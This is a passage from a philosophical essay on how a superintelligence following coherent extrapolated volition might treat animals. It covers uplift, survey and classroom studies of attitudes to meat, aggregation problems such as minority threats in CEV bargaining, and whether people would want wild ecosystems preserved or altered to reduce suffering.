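Some philosophers think we should raise the intelligence of actual animals, a change they call *uplift*. Moret cites three kinds of argument for it. Chan (2009) argues that refusing animals the enhancements we would allow humans is a prejudice in favor of our own species. Dvorsky (2008) appeals to John Rawls's theory of justice, and Paez and Magaña (2023) appeal to democracy. In a summary of their argument, Magaña and Paez write that animals are vulnerable because they cannot express their interests as they see them, organize, or hold their representatives to account. They argue that if the technology existed, we would have an obligation to give animals these abilities, though other reasons could outweigh it. They think this might protect animals better than appointing special representatives. Paez and Magaña (2026) have trustees deliberate on animals' behalf,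 which requires no change to the animals.

The democratic argument faces the same dilemma as the brilliant hen. An uplifted hen could express her interests as she saw them, but they might no longer be the interests she had in the cage. Uplift would help her only if she was still the same individual afterwards. If it replaced her, it would be closer to killing her and giving her body to someone else.

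Whether an animal would survive uplift depends on what makes her the same individual over time. On the *somatic* account, she is a living organism, and she survives as long as her metabolism keeps going. Surgeons could then enlarge her brain without ending her. On the *psychological* account, she survives only if her mental life is continuous. Moret takes conditions for this from Bostrom. The changes must be gradual, and they must add abilities without removing old ones or her opportunities to use them. She must keep her memories, many of her basic desires and her relationships. A human must also choose each step freely and be able to fit it into the story of his life. Since animals cannot do this, Paez and Magaña propose instead that uplift should not undermine an animal's control over her life.

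A hen could meet most of these conditions if she kept dust-bathing and living with the same companions while she slowly learned to talk. But Paez and Magaña's substitute is much weaker than what it replaces. A person who chooses each step has some say in what he becomes, whereas a hen could keep full control of where she walks and what she eats while people decided what kind of mind she would have in ten years.

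Extrapolating a hen's wishes need not change the hen herself. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy objects that CEV would replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by AI. Moret answers that the AI would improve only its models, so everyone would go on existing as before. He is right that editing a model of a hen doesn't end the hen, but her survival doesn't make the wishes derived from the model hers. Even full psychological continuity would not guarantee that. A woman of forty is the same individual as the girl she was at six, but we can't learn what the girl wanted for lunch from the woman's taste for olives.

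crazy88 warns that accurate simulations might also create new moral agents, to whom someone would be responsible. If a model of the caged hen were detailed enough to feel, the AI would be confining a second sentient hen to learn the first one's wishes.

Changing the model of an animal could also lead the AI to change the animal itself, because the AI acts on the models' preferences. Moret expects improved models either to leave living beings as they are or to favor enhancements that preserve their identity. One respondent to Sobel thought that an ideal self who found ordinary life unbearable would not recommend death, because it could instead recommend raising the ordinary self to its own level. If the improved model of a caged hen recommended this for the hen, the AI would have to decide whether to follow the advice, and the hen could not say whether she wanted to become a being that would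 endorse the change.

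## What would humans on reflection want for animals?

If the AI extrapolates only human volition, what happens to animals depends on what humans would want for them on reflection. Nobody can run the extrapolation, so the evidence has to come from what people now say about animals, how they treat them, and whether either changes when they learn more.

### Why reflection might help the hen

Many people say they want animals treated far better than they are. In October 2020, the Sentience Institute, an American research organization, polled 1,113 US adults, balanced to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity and income. According to Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020*, 50.7% supported radical changes such as a ban on factory farming, and 35.6% wanted an end to all animal farming. Yet 62.2% also thought farm animals were treated well, and 80.1% said their own meat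 and dairy came from animals treated humanely. On average, they believed about 69% of farm animals came from factory farms, but the real figure is close to 99%.

Someone can favor a ban on factory farming because they think it would close only the farms that supply other people. The 50.7% is therefore poor evidence of how many Americans would accept a ban that made their own chicken more expensive. But these mistakes are encouraging for anyone who trusts CEV, because CEV is based on what people would want if they "knew more", and knowing more would correct them. A man who buys chicken because he wrongly thinks the bird lived well is making the same kind of mistake as Fred, who asks for the wrong box.

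A superintelligence would also remove most people's reason for harming hens. They want the taste of chicken, and a superintelligence could presumably make the same meat without a bird. Yudkowsky doubts that most of humanity would get much out of hurting animals in such a world. If he is right, people would not have to care about hens very much to protect them, because they would not have to give up chicken. But bullfights and hunts need a real animal, and some people who value them now might go on valuing them.

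In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens (2026) says he has lost much of his confidence that a superintelligence (ASI) with human values would be good for animals. A decade earlier, he expected researchers to build something like CEV, and he felt fairly sure that it would recognize factory farming as wrong. He now says he doesn't know what to think, mainly because AI companies aren't trying to build anything like CEV. They give their systems something closer to a list of virtues, and he cannot tell how an AI would weigh animal welfare against the other items.

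He has not lost faith in CEV to the same extent. He gives a solution like CEV an 80% chance of being good for animals, and today's methods 50%. He thinks there is a 30% chance that people will solve the problem the first way and a 15% chance that something like today's methods will work. Together, these estimates imply that a successful solution has a (30 × 80 + 15 × 50) / 45, or 70%, chance of being good for animals. The numbers are guesses, and he calls the post speculation.

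### Would people change their conduct or their minds?

Reflection should narrow the gap between what people believe and what they do, but it could change either one. Someone who thinks it is wrong to cage hens but buys their eggs could stop buying the eggs or decide that cages are acceptable.

Moral philosophers are useful to study because they think about such questions for a living. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, compared 198 professors of ethics with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. According to *Meat Philosophy*, a blog post that quotes the results, 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other fields. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they had eaten meat at dinner the evening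 before.

The gap was widest among women philosophers born in 1960 or later. Of these women, 81% said that regularly eating mammals was bad and 38% had eaten one the evening before, so at least 19% did both. Eating meat at one dinner doesn't show that they ate it regularly, and some may have been cutting back. However, Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, adds that among people who were not strict vegetarians, opinion made little if any difference. Those who thought eating meat was somewhat bad were about as likely as anyone else to have just eaten it.

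CEV would treat these philosophers differently depending on why they ate the meat. If one of them wishes she had more willpower, the AI should extrapolate a version of her who has it, and that version would act on her belief. If she would abandon the belief as soon as it required any sacrifice, what she eats is better evidence of what she wants. The survey can't distinguish these two cases. It also can't show that reflection produced the ethicists' opinions, because people who already worry about how farms treat animals may be more likely to take up ethics.

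If cheap meat could be made without animals, the difference would matter less, because nobody would have to choose between their principles and eating meat. The difference would matter more for other things people might want from animals.

Moret doubts human concern for other species partly because of research by Caviola and colleagues, which he cites as evidence that people care much more about those who are close and similar to them. Hens are less like us in most respects than any human is. This preference does not have to come from a mistake. A mother who learned every fact about every child in the world would probably still love her own the most, and few people would want an AI to correct her. If people feel the same way about their own species, learning more may not change that.

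But a mother's love for her own children does not make her willing to keep her neighbor's children in cages. Someone who prefers their own kind would rescue them first from a fire, but can still be kind to everyone else when there is no fire.

Moret thinks factory farms are evidence of something worse than partiality, because humans have caused immense suffering for what he considers an almost negligible pleasure. He asks us to imagine a world in which men tortured women on the same scale as we hurt animals. We would have less trust in a CEV based only on men in that world than in ours, so what humans have done to animals should also lower our trust in a CEV based only on humans.

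He is right that the record should lower our confidence, but how much it should do so depends on whether people would have behaved this way if they had known what they were doing. The poll shows that many are badly misinformed about how farms treat animals. But people may prefer not to know, and those who avoid finding out may not care much when told. People also know some of the relevant facts, since 91.7% in the same poll said that animals feel pain in roughly the same way as humans.

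### What does an hour of moral philosophy do?

A direct way to test whether reflection helps animals is to get people to reflect and then see what they do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tried this with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at a Californian university. Singer and Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel, after his work on ethicists, expected no detectable change.

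About half the students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch a short video with footage from factory farms. The others did the same kind of work on charitable giving. In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

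The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. So Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. But in a second test, the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 10% of each group spent it on a meal without meat.

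This experiment had two weaknesses. All the instructors who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, and the video might have had more effect than the arguments. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) addressed both with 730 new students. Most of the instructors ate meat, and only half the students saw a video. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it, and the video made no difference to this. The share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23% among the 113 students whose receipts were available, and hardly changed among 226 students who had not taken the class.

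Students of meat-eating instructors cut back about as much as students of vegetarian instructors. Students who had only read and talked also bought less meat, down from 30% to 25%, but the drop was barely significant. Few if any students became vegetarians. Even after the class, 20% of purchases by students who called eating such meat unethical contained meat, compared with 26% for those who did not.

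Unlike the survey of ethicists, these experiments had a comparison group, which shows that the teaching caused the change. But they lasted weeks, and CEV refers to something more like a lifetime of thought. The effect might also shrink with time. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of economics students in which a lesson on climate and health reduced meat from 58% of purchases to 54%, but the students had roughly returned to their old habits by the end of the year. This reversal would matter a great deal for CEV if the students had thought it over and decided that meat was worth it, but not if they had merely forgotten the lesson, because the AI would model a person who remembers it.

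The students also read only one side. An AI that let people "consider all the arguments" would have to include the best defenses of eating meat, which the instructors could cover only briefly. Reading a moral argument did not always move students towards its conclusion either. Students in the charity group read an article by Singer against spending money on luxuries, and were afterwards less inclined to avoid luxuries than those who had studied the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the argument may have annoyed them, or that they now saw more clearly how much they would have to give up.

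Why people change also matters. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption*, a 2025 paper, 102 British students watched a video and then chose a meal for a formal dinner. About 20% of those who saw a video on the environment or on the ethics of animal farming chose the plant-based meal, and none of those who saw an unrelated video did. The groups were too small to show whether either video alone had an effect. If the environmental video caused most of the effect, the result would be little evidence of concern for hens, since someone who gives up beef for the climate may eat more chicken.

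Together, these findings are good evidence that some people become more concerned about farmed animals when they think about them, at least for a while. They are much weaker evidence of what billions of people from every culture would conclude after far more thought than anyone has ever given the question. All three studies that used receipts took place in southern California.

### Could reflecting people agree?

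After decades of argument, philosophers still disagree about animals. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that both are permissible, 26% that eating animals is wrong but eating products such as eggs and milk is not, and 18% that both are wrong. Disapproval of eating animals was more common among specialists, at 54% in normative ethics and 57% in applied ethics.

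Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus what share of philosophers would say that eating animals and animal products is impermissible. The 65 forecasters settled on about 43%, more than twice the actual figure. Predicting what humanity would think after centuries is much harder than predicting what living philosophers already think.

The split may exaggerate how much philosophers disagree about the hen in the cage, because the survey asked about eating animals in general. Someone can think it permissible to eat a hen who has lived well and still object to the cage. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that most philosophers who write on the subject agree that a typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, and differ mainly over whether doing so is a duty or merely good. Philosophers who write on the subject may care more about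 animals than others do. But if extrapolated humans also agreed that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, the AI would let the hen out of her cage, even if they never agreed on whether anyone may kill her.

The conclusions people reach may also depend on who helps them think. In the first teaching experiment, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one instructor's students to 59% among another's, although they had all read the same article. An AI could expose its model of each person to thousands of imaginary teachers and look for a conclusion the model reached with all of them. If a person's view of hens varied with the teacher, it would have high *spread* in Yudkowsky's sense, and the AI should give it less weight.

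### Five people against ninety-five

CEV might protect animals even if not everyone wanted it to, because it weighs how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. Yudkowsky argues that vegans therefore don't need to seize control of the process.

Suppose that 100 people must decide whether to keep hens in cages. Five want the hens out, with a strength of 100 each, and the other 95 would slightly prefer to keep the cages, with a strength of 1 each. If the AI adds up the strengths, it gets 500 for letting the hens out and 95 against, so the hens go free. Even one person who cared that much would outweigh 99 people with the slight preference, by 100 to 99.

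The result changes if the majority gains more from the harm. If the 95 care with an average strength of about 5.3, they cancel out the five, and at a strength of 10 they win by 950 to 500. They could care this much without wishing animals any harm. Moret worries that a future civilization might run detailed simulations of history or nature for research, and that these could contain animals that really suffer. Millions of people might badly want such simulations so they could see how their ancestors lived.

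The five can also lose by caring about too many things. Suppose each of them has 100 points of influence to divide among ten decisions about animals, from hens to farmed fish. If they divide their points equally, they put a combined 50 on each decision. The other 95 people can then win all ten by 95 to 50 if each of them puts one point on every decision. Whether advocates should have to use their influence to keep animals safe at all is a separate dispute, but if they do, they may not have enough to protect them all.

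These sums assume that the AI can compare how strongly different people feel, and that the five would still care so much after reflection. Present-day politics gives some reason to doubt that many people care that much. More than a third of Americans told the Sentience Institute that they wanted to end animal farming, but Metaculus forecasters see only a 1% chance that the United States will ban commercial farming of cows, pigs and chickens for meat before 2041. Part of the difference is that votes count equally however strongly people feel. But minorities who care intensely often get their way by organizing, and politicians would find it hard to ignore a third of the country if those people cared with a strength of 100.

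### When the majority wants the harm

In Yudkowsky's case, 90% of people are content to hurt artificial people, and a minority with intense objections would lose. He supposes that the majority would get so much out of ruling over their victims that they would outweigh everyone who objected. For example, if 90 people each had a preference of strength 20 and the other ten each had one of strength 100, the majority would win by 1,800 to 1,000.

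Under the contributors' veto that he suggests as a remedy, the AI first works out everyone's CEV. It then works out a CEV for the contributors alone, which can accept or reject the first result but cannot amend it. If the contributors' CEV rejects the result, the AI extrapolates humanity again, this time discarding any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' CEV also rejects the new result, the AI shuts down safely.

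Yudkowsky thinks those whose wishes the AI discards would have no grounds for complaint, since anyone who believes it is acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly object to being treated the same way.

The remedy would help hens only if the contributors cared about them, because it takes effect only if the contributors reject the first result. Even then, the outcome would depend on whether "others" includes hens. If it does, the AI would discard every part of humanity that would ignore a hen's welfare, which might leave very little. If it includes only people, a man who is kind to other people but feels nothing for hens would pass the test, and the second result might treat hens no better than the first.

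### How a cruel minority could take everything

A procedure that gives small groups a lot of influence may also give it to people who want to do harm. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found this problem in a version of CEV that Yudkowsky had based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's. In that version, each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament who bargains with the others over what the AI should do. The delegates must bargain as if the AI would pick one vote at random and carry it out, although it never does. This gives small groups bargaining power, because everyone else has to treat them as having some chance of getting their way completely.

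Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and sincerely want heretics to suffer as much as possible. The heretics' delegates must act as if there were a small chance of this. To remove that chance, they would agree to a guaranteed but lesser punishment, and the fanatics would accept. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, because it only has to be much less bad than the worst a superintelligence could devise.

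In Yudkowsky's simpler version, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If each of the others values heaven at 1, hell at −100 and an empty future at 0, then a random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to each of them. They would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand every resource in the universe in return for not building hell. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023 and agreed that the bargaining should not start from a random draw.

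Under that rule, people who care about animals would be especially easy to threaten. If a few people sincerely wanted to fill planets with suffering hens, an advocate's delegate would give up almost anything to prevent it. The more strongly the advocate felt, the more the delegate would give up, even though strength of feeling is what won the vote for the five.

Cederborg points out that without the random draw, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else, and the five who cared about hens would have much less to bargain with. Other rules might avoid both problems. He suggests that the AI should ignore a preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to hurt Steve would then not count, and they could not use it as a threat. But the rule protects only those whose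 wishes the AI extrapolates, so under a human-only CEV, a wish to hurt a hen would still count.

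## Would humans on reflection want ecosystems preserved?

Anyone who objects to a farmer caging a hen knows what to change, but much of the harm to wild animals comes from hunger, disease and other animals. Someone who would free the hen might still want the AI to leave a forest as it is, because they value the forest itself. The AI would need to know whether humans would want to keep the forest, as well as whether the forest has preferences or interests of its own.

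### Does a forest have interests?

A forest contains many creatures that want things, but it has no brain or beliefs of its own, so the AI would find no volition in the forest itself to extrapolate. The forest could still have interests, as some philosophers think an oak does, if things can go well or badly for it as a whole.

Aldo Leopold, an American forester and conservationist, wrote in 1949 that the right thing to do is whatever helps a community of living things keep its "integrity, stability, and beauty". Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* objects that views like his put the good of the whole above the interests of its members, although only the members can feel anything. If deer are eating all the young oaks in a wood, for example, Leopold's rule seems to favor shooting some of the deer. Few people would accept the same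 reasoning about a human population that was wearing out its land.

J. Baird Callicott, a leading defender of Leopold, bases the moral claims of ecosystems on human feelings. *How ecological collectives are morally considerable* traces this approach from David Hume, who based morality on feelings such as sympathy, through Darwin, who explained how such feelings evolved, to Leopold, who extended them to the land. People can be loyal to a country as well as to its citizens, and they can care about a forest in a similar way. This may well explain why people protect forests. But it gives the forest a claim only because humans have these feelings, so the claim would fade if the feelings faded on reflection. A human-only CEV already takes human feelings into account.

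The philosopher Harley Cahen denies that ecosystems have interests. He thinks that a thing's goals can give it interests, but that the by-products of its parts' behavior cannot. In a wood with foxes and rabbits, more fox cubs survive when rabbits are plentiful, and they eat more rabbits. When rabbits become scarce, foxes starve and the rabbits recover. The number of rabbits may stay within a narrow range for centuries. This can look like a goal of the wood, but it is a by-product of each fox trying to eat. An oak is different, because natural selection favored oaks whose parts kept the tree alive. Stability could be the wood's own goal only if selection favored some whole communities of species over others, and mainstream biology explains evolution mostly by selection among individuals.

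In *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*, McShane (2014) defends ecosystems against arguments of this kind from biocentrists who think that every organism has interests but no ecosystem does. They say that pleasure and pain are only tools some organisms use to pursue biological goals, and that amoebas pursue the same goals by other means. As with the oak's roots, they use natural selection to identify an organism's goals. Ecosystems don't reproduce, so selection cannot have favored their traits for anything.

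McShane replies that biologists no longer treat "what natural selection acts on" as one kind of thing. Genes make copies of themselves, while organisms, groups and perhaps ecosystems interact with their surroundings in ways that affect which genes survive. Species or genes carry the resulting adaptations. None of these roles applies to every organism but to nothing larger. She also argues that past selection is a poor guide to what is good for an organism now. For example, turtle hatchlings crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which led their ancestors to the sea but now leads some hatchlings towards hotel lights.

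The hatchlings are a real problem for anyone who defines interests by evolutionary history, but they don't show that a forest has interests. Neither does the fact that ecosystems can affect which genes survive. A beaver's dam creates a lake that helps the beaver's genes spread, but the lake is like a nest, useful to the beaver and with no goal of its own. McShane accepts that she has only removed an obstacle. A defender of ecosystem interests would still have to show that health or biodiversity is good for the ecosystem, not just for us.

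An AI trying to serve an ecosystem would run into this difficulty. In Colorado, people restore farmland to the shortgrass prairie that grew there before, but as the climate changes, that prairie may no longer be able to survive there. The AI could water the grass, bring in species from warmer places, or let the land turn into something else. To judge which of these was best for a deer, it could look at how long she would live and how she would feel. It would be harder to judge which was best for the prairie, because it isn't clear whether turning into scrub would kill the prairie or only change it.

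### What do people want a forest for?

If a forest has no volition and no clear interests, its future under a human-only CEV depends on what humans want. Some want it because it supplies timber and keeps a town's water clean. Others love how it looks and sounds. Others think it is good that the forest exists, even if nobody ever visits it.

A superintelligence would probably weaken the first reason, since it could presumably clean the water without trees. It might also be able to copy the forest's beauty. If something else could do everything the forest does for us, only people who want the forest for its own sake would still have a reason to keep it.

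The philosopher Richard Routley tried to show in 1973 that most of us already value nature in this way. He imagined the last person alive after the world system collapses, a man who painlessly destroys every living thing he can, plant or animal. Routley thought this was plainly wrong. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, explains that Routley meant the case as a counterexample to a principle he found throughout Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man has no one else to harm. McShane, in *Environmental Ethics*, points out that if nature mattered only because it serves human interests, there would be nothing wrong with destroying it once those interests had gone.

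Routley's case does not require trees to have rights. He said that mutilating a tree can be wrong even if the tree has no right not to be mutilated. Lamb adds that the original case does not even commit Routley to saying that living things are valuable in themselves. Routley claims only that the man acts wrongly, and leaves open why.

### Would the verdict on the last man survive reflection?

Several things could make us condemn the last man even if we did not value plants for their own sake. He kills animals, and a deer who dies painlessly still loses the rest of her life. So suppose the animals have already died out. We may also be imagining that someone will find the forest later, or that new animals will evolve there. So suppose the sun will sterilize the planet in a century whatever he does. Finally, we may dislike a man who destroys things for no reason. So suppose there is no man,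 and a lightning fire burns the last plants on Earth.

Many people would probably find the fire less troubling than the man. Some would still think the world had lost something, and it isn't obvious that learning more facts would change their minds. But these cases show that the reaction to Routley's story has several causes, and the AI would have to separate them before it could tell what people wanted.

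The philosopher G. E. Moore considered a similar case in 1903. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody could ever see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. By 1912, he had come to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience. Lamb traces these changes and notes that Richard and Val Routley were still appealing to beautiful worlds without conscious beings in 1980. Careful philosophers can evidently reflect on the same kind of case for years and disagree, so the AI might find a lot of spread here.

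Nobody, including the last man, gains anything by destroying the forest. So even if people on reflection still thought he was wrong to destroy it, this would show at most that they prefer a living forest to none when keeping it harms nobody. If the animals in a real forest suffer terribly, keeping it lets that suffering continue.

### Is there more suffering than happiness in nature?

In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed. A frog may lay thousands of eggs, so nearly all her young die early, often because they starve or are eaten. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) proposed that scientists study what such lives feel like. He defined an animal's welfare as its total enjoyment minus its total suffering over time, and argued that animals that die before they can mate probably have negative welfare. Since most animals in many species die that early,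 he concluded that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment.

He supported this with a model from economics. Suppose that *n* animals fail to reproduce for every one that succeeds, and that each success brings enjoyment *E* and each failure brings suffering *S*. Both feelings motivate animals, but producing them uses resources such as energy, *C*<sub>E</sub> for each success and *C*<sub>S</sub> for each failure. In the model, natural selection maximizes *E* + *S* while the total resources used, *C*<sub>E</sub> + *nC*<sub>S</sub>, stay fixed. Because failure happens *n* times as often, selection favors using less on each one, so each failed animal suffers less than a successful one enjoys. Ng thought that the number of failures would more than make up for this, so that total suffering, *nS*, would exceed *E*.

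His proof contained a mistake, which he later corrected with a co-author. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, show that the result depends on how quickly extra spending stops producing extra feeling. Ng had assumed only that returns diminish, so that each additional unit of cost buys a little less feeling than the last. But returns can diminish quickly or slowly. Suppose that feeling equals cost raised to some power below 1, and that eight animals fail for each one that succeeds. If each failed animal suffers 1 unit, the model gives these totals:

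| Feeling grows as cost to the power of | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the eight failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 512 | 8 |

Returns diminish in all three rows, but suffering exceeds enjoyment only in the first. More generally, Groff and Ng prove that suffering predominates if returns would still diminish after squaring the amount of feeling. They know of no good evidence on whether real animals meet this condition, so they conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either more suffering or more enjoyment.

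Some readers took the correction as good news, because it suggests that animals almost certain to die young may suffer less when they do. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, thinks this is plausible for adult mayflies, which live only a day or two and gain little from avoiding injury. It is much less plausible for sea turtles, because although most hatchlings die, survivors may live for 50 to 80 years and need to learn from pain throughout their lives. There is no evolutionary advantage in feeling pain only after the most dangerous period is over. Hunger can't fade with repetition either, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Parasites and arthritis can also cause pain that does the animal no good.

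These are good reasons not to rely on the hopeful version of the model, but they don't show that suffering predominates. Gloor himself thinks that the models provide little evidence either way, and that people would learn more by studying the lives of particular animals. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* also warns that some writers, in correcting a rosy picture of nature, have exaggerated how much animals suffer.

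A superintelligence might be able to find out how hatchlings and frogs feel. The extrapolated humans in CEV would then know this, but they would still have to decide what to do about it.

### Should anyone protect prey from predators?

Critics of animal rights once argued that the idea was absurd because, if a deer has a right to live, humans must save her from wolves. Some defenders of animals answer that we should never interfere in nature, and others that we could not do it successfully. The second answer would matter little for an AI that could work out the consequences of interfering and act on them.

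The philosopher Oscar Horta is among those who think that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, and that this suffering matters even when humans have not caused it. Groff and Ng report that the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in *The New York Times* in 2010 that people of good will should hope for predatory species to die out gradually. They add that some authors go further and think animal suffering can justify destroying habitats.

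These positions conflict with Leopold's. Removing the wolves from a forest would destroy part of the community he wanted to preserve, even if every deer in it was better off. It might not help the deer either, since more of them could starve. Ng, who wanted to reduce suffering in nature in the long run, favored "extreme caution" before doing anything that might disturb the biosphere. Gloor gives similar advice even to people who are convinced that suffering predominates, because large interventions may be irreversible and have unforeseen effects.

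This kind of caution depends on present ignorance, so a well-informed superintelligence would have much less reason to hold back. Leopold's objection would remain, because he valued the community itself.

### What did 99 Irish citizens decide?

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss was something like a small experiment in reflection on nature. Ninety-nine randomly selected members of the public deliberated over a series of meetings and voted on recommendations in November 2022. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, 83% voted for a referendum on protecting biodiversity in the constitution.

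The Citizens' Assembly also recommended that the amendment include "substantive and procedural" rights for both people and nature. According to *Irish citizens' assembly wants to protect biodiversity*, the rights for people could include a right to a clean, healthy and safe environment, a right to a stable climate, and similar rights for future generations. The Irish Wildlife Trust told Agriland, a farming news site, that the rights for nature would let nature appear in court and assert its right to exist, thrive and evolve.

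A proposal to encourage the public to eat a more plant-based diet was less popular. About 60% of the members voted for it, according to The Irish Times' *Citizens' assembly on biodiversity loss calls for switch to more plant-based diet* (2023). Ní Shúilleabháin called this one of the "more robust discussions", and the members changed the wording from "eating less meat". The Government of Ireland's *Report on Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* responds to the assembly's 159 recommendations.

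The assembly is better evidence about CEV than an ordinary poll, because its members had time to learn and argue, and nobody chose them for their love of wildlife. Its votes suggest that people who think about nature together can agree to protect it, and that many are willing to frame that protection as rights. But rights for nature were packaged with rights to clean air and a stable climate, so a member who cared only about human uses of nature could have voted for both. Members also voted to hold a referendum, which is not quite the same as voting for the amendment.

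More importantly, the members were choosing between protecting nature and continuing to lose it. They did not have to choose between an ordinary forest and one in which fewer animals suffered. The sector-by-sector topics they later took up ranged from peatlands to invasive species but did not include the welfare of wild animals. If the members had spent one of their weekends on parasites and starving fawns, they might still have wanted to protect forests, but perhaps not exactly as they are.

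Some countries have already given nature legal rights. Ecuador put them in its constitution in 2008, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with people appointed to speak for it. These decisions show that nature matters to people in a way that ordinary pollution rules don't express. Legal personhood doesn't show that a river has interests, since companies are legal persons too. The river's representatives must also decide what it would want, and they have no way to confirm their answer with the river.

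### How much interference would people accept?

*Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes* (Sleegers, Moss and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 830 people in the United Kingdom about helping wild animals. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 6.39 for helping them in natural disasters, 5.65 for vaccinating and healing them, and 5.55 for providing for their basic needs. It fell to 4.02 for controlling their fertility and 2.64 for genetic manipulation. So most participants did not think that people should always leave nature alone, but they tended to oppose altering the animals' genes.

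People who cared more about wild animals were clearly more likely to support vaccination, but caring had almost no connection with support for genetic manipulation, so indifference does not seem to explain the dislike of it. Some people may have thought it unsafe, in which case better information could change their minds. Others may think that a fox without the urge to hunt is no longer really a fox, and evidence of safety would not address that objection.

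On average, participants also agreed that wild animals live pleasant lives when humans leave them alone (5.05 out of 7). If this is false, CEV would correct it. Participants who held this view were, if anything, slightly more supportive of intervention than those who did not, which suggests that simply telling people how much wild animals suffer might not persuade them to redesign nature. But this comparison is between different people, so it can't show what would happen if someone who held the view gave it up.

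Their answers may also depend on what they have just been thinking about. In Animal Charity Evaluators' 2016 study *Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting Wild-animal Suffering?*, 612 people each saw one of three leaflets. Two were against eating animal products, one because farms are cruel and the other because farming damages the environment, and the third was about homeless shelters. The environmental leaflet seemed to make people less supportive of intervening in nature to reduce suffering. The effect was small, and the leaflet hardly increased opposition to destroying habitats, though the charity had expected it to. Still, if one leaflet can shift someone's view at all, the AI should not trust an extrapolation in which people think only about the beauty of the forest or only about the animals that die in it.

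### Four futures for one forest

A large forest might have oaks, frogs, songbirds, deer and wolves. Worms live in the guts of the deer, and many fawns starve in hard winters. The AI could do one of four things with this forest.

1. *Leave it.* The wolves hunt, the fawns starve, and the AI only keeps humans from damaging the forest.
2. *Preserve it and reduce the suffering.* The AI removes the worms, treats injuries, and perhaps numbs a deer's pain when the wolves catch her.
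3. *Replace it with a version that has no sentient victims.* The trees are real, but machines that feel nothing take the place of the animals as they die out.
4. *End it.* The AI clears the land and uses it for something else.

Ending the forest would probably draw the strongest objections, because it would take away everything people value in the forest and would be hard to undo. Even people who want to end the suffering there would not need this option, since the replacement would end it too. If the AI followed Yudkowsky's rule that a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes", a firm minority could probably save the forest. Even without that rule, the forest might be safe if few people strongly wanted to clear the land.

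The replacement would suit people who want clean water or a pleasant walk, provided the machines were good enough. People who want the forest for its own sake would object, much as an art lover would object to a museum replacing its paintings with perfect copies. People who think that many animals enjoy their lives would also object, because if the songbirds are mostly happy, replacing them would remove a great deal of happiness along with the fawns' suffering. The case for the replacement would be much stronger if nearly all the animals turned out to have lives worse than no life at all, but Groff and Ng's result does not justify assuming this now.

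Reducing the suffering looks like the best compromise. A walker would see the same trees and hear the same birds, and the British survey suggests that people like several of the methods. The AI could also begin in one valley and stop if people regretted it. But the popular methods would not work for long on their own. If the AI saved every fawn, the deer would multiply until they ran out of food. The AI would then have to let some die or prevent some births, and people were evenly balanced on controlling fertility. The change would have to be enormous for frogs, because a frog that lays thousands of eggs cannot have thousands of surviving young year after year.

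Anyone who values wildness would also object to a machine controlling which fawns are born and how much a bite hurts. The forest would still have its trees and wolves, but it would be more like a well-run zoo. This objection might survive reflection, because it does not depend on a mistake about how the animals feel.

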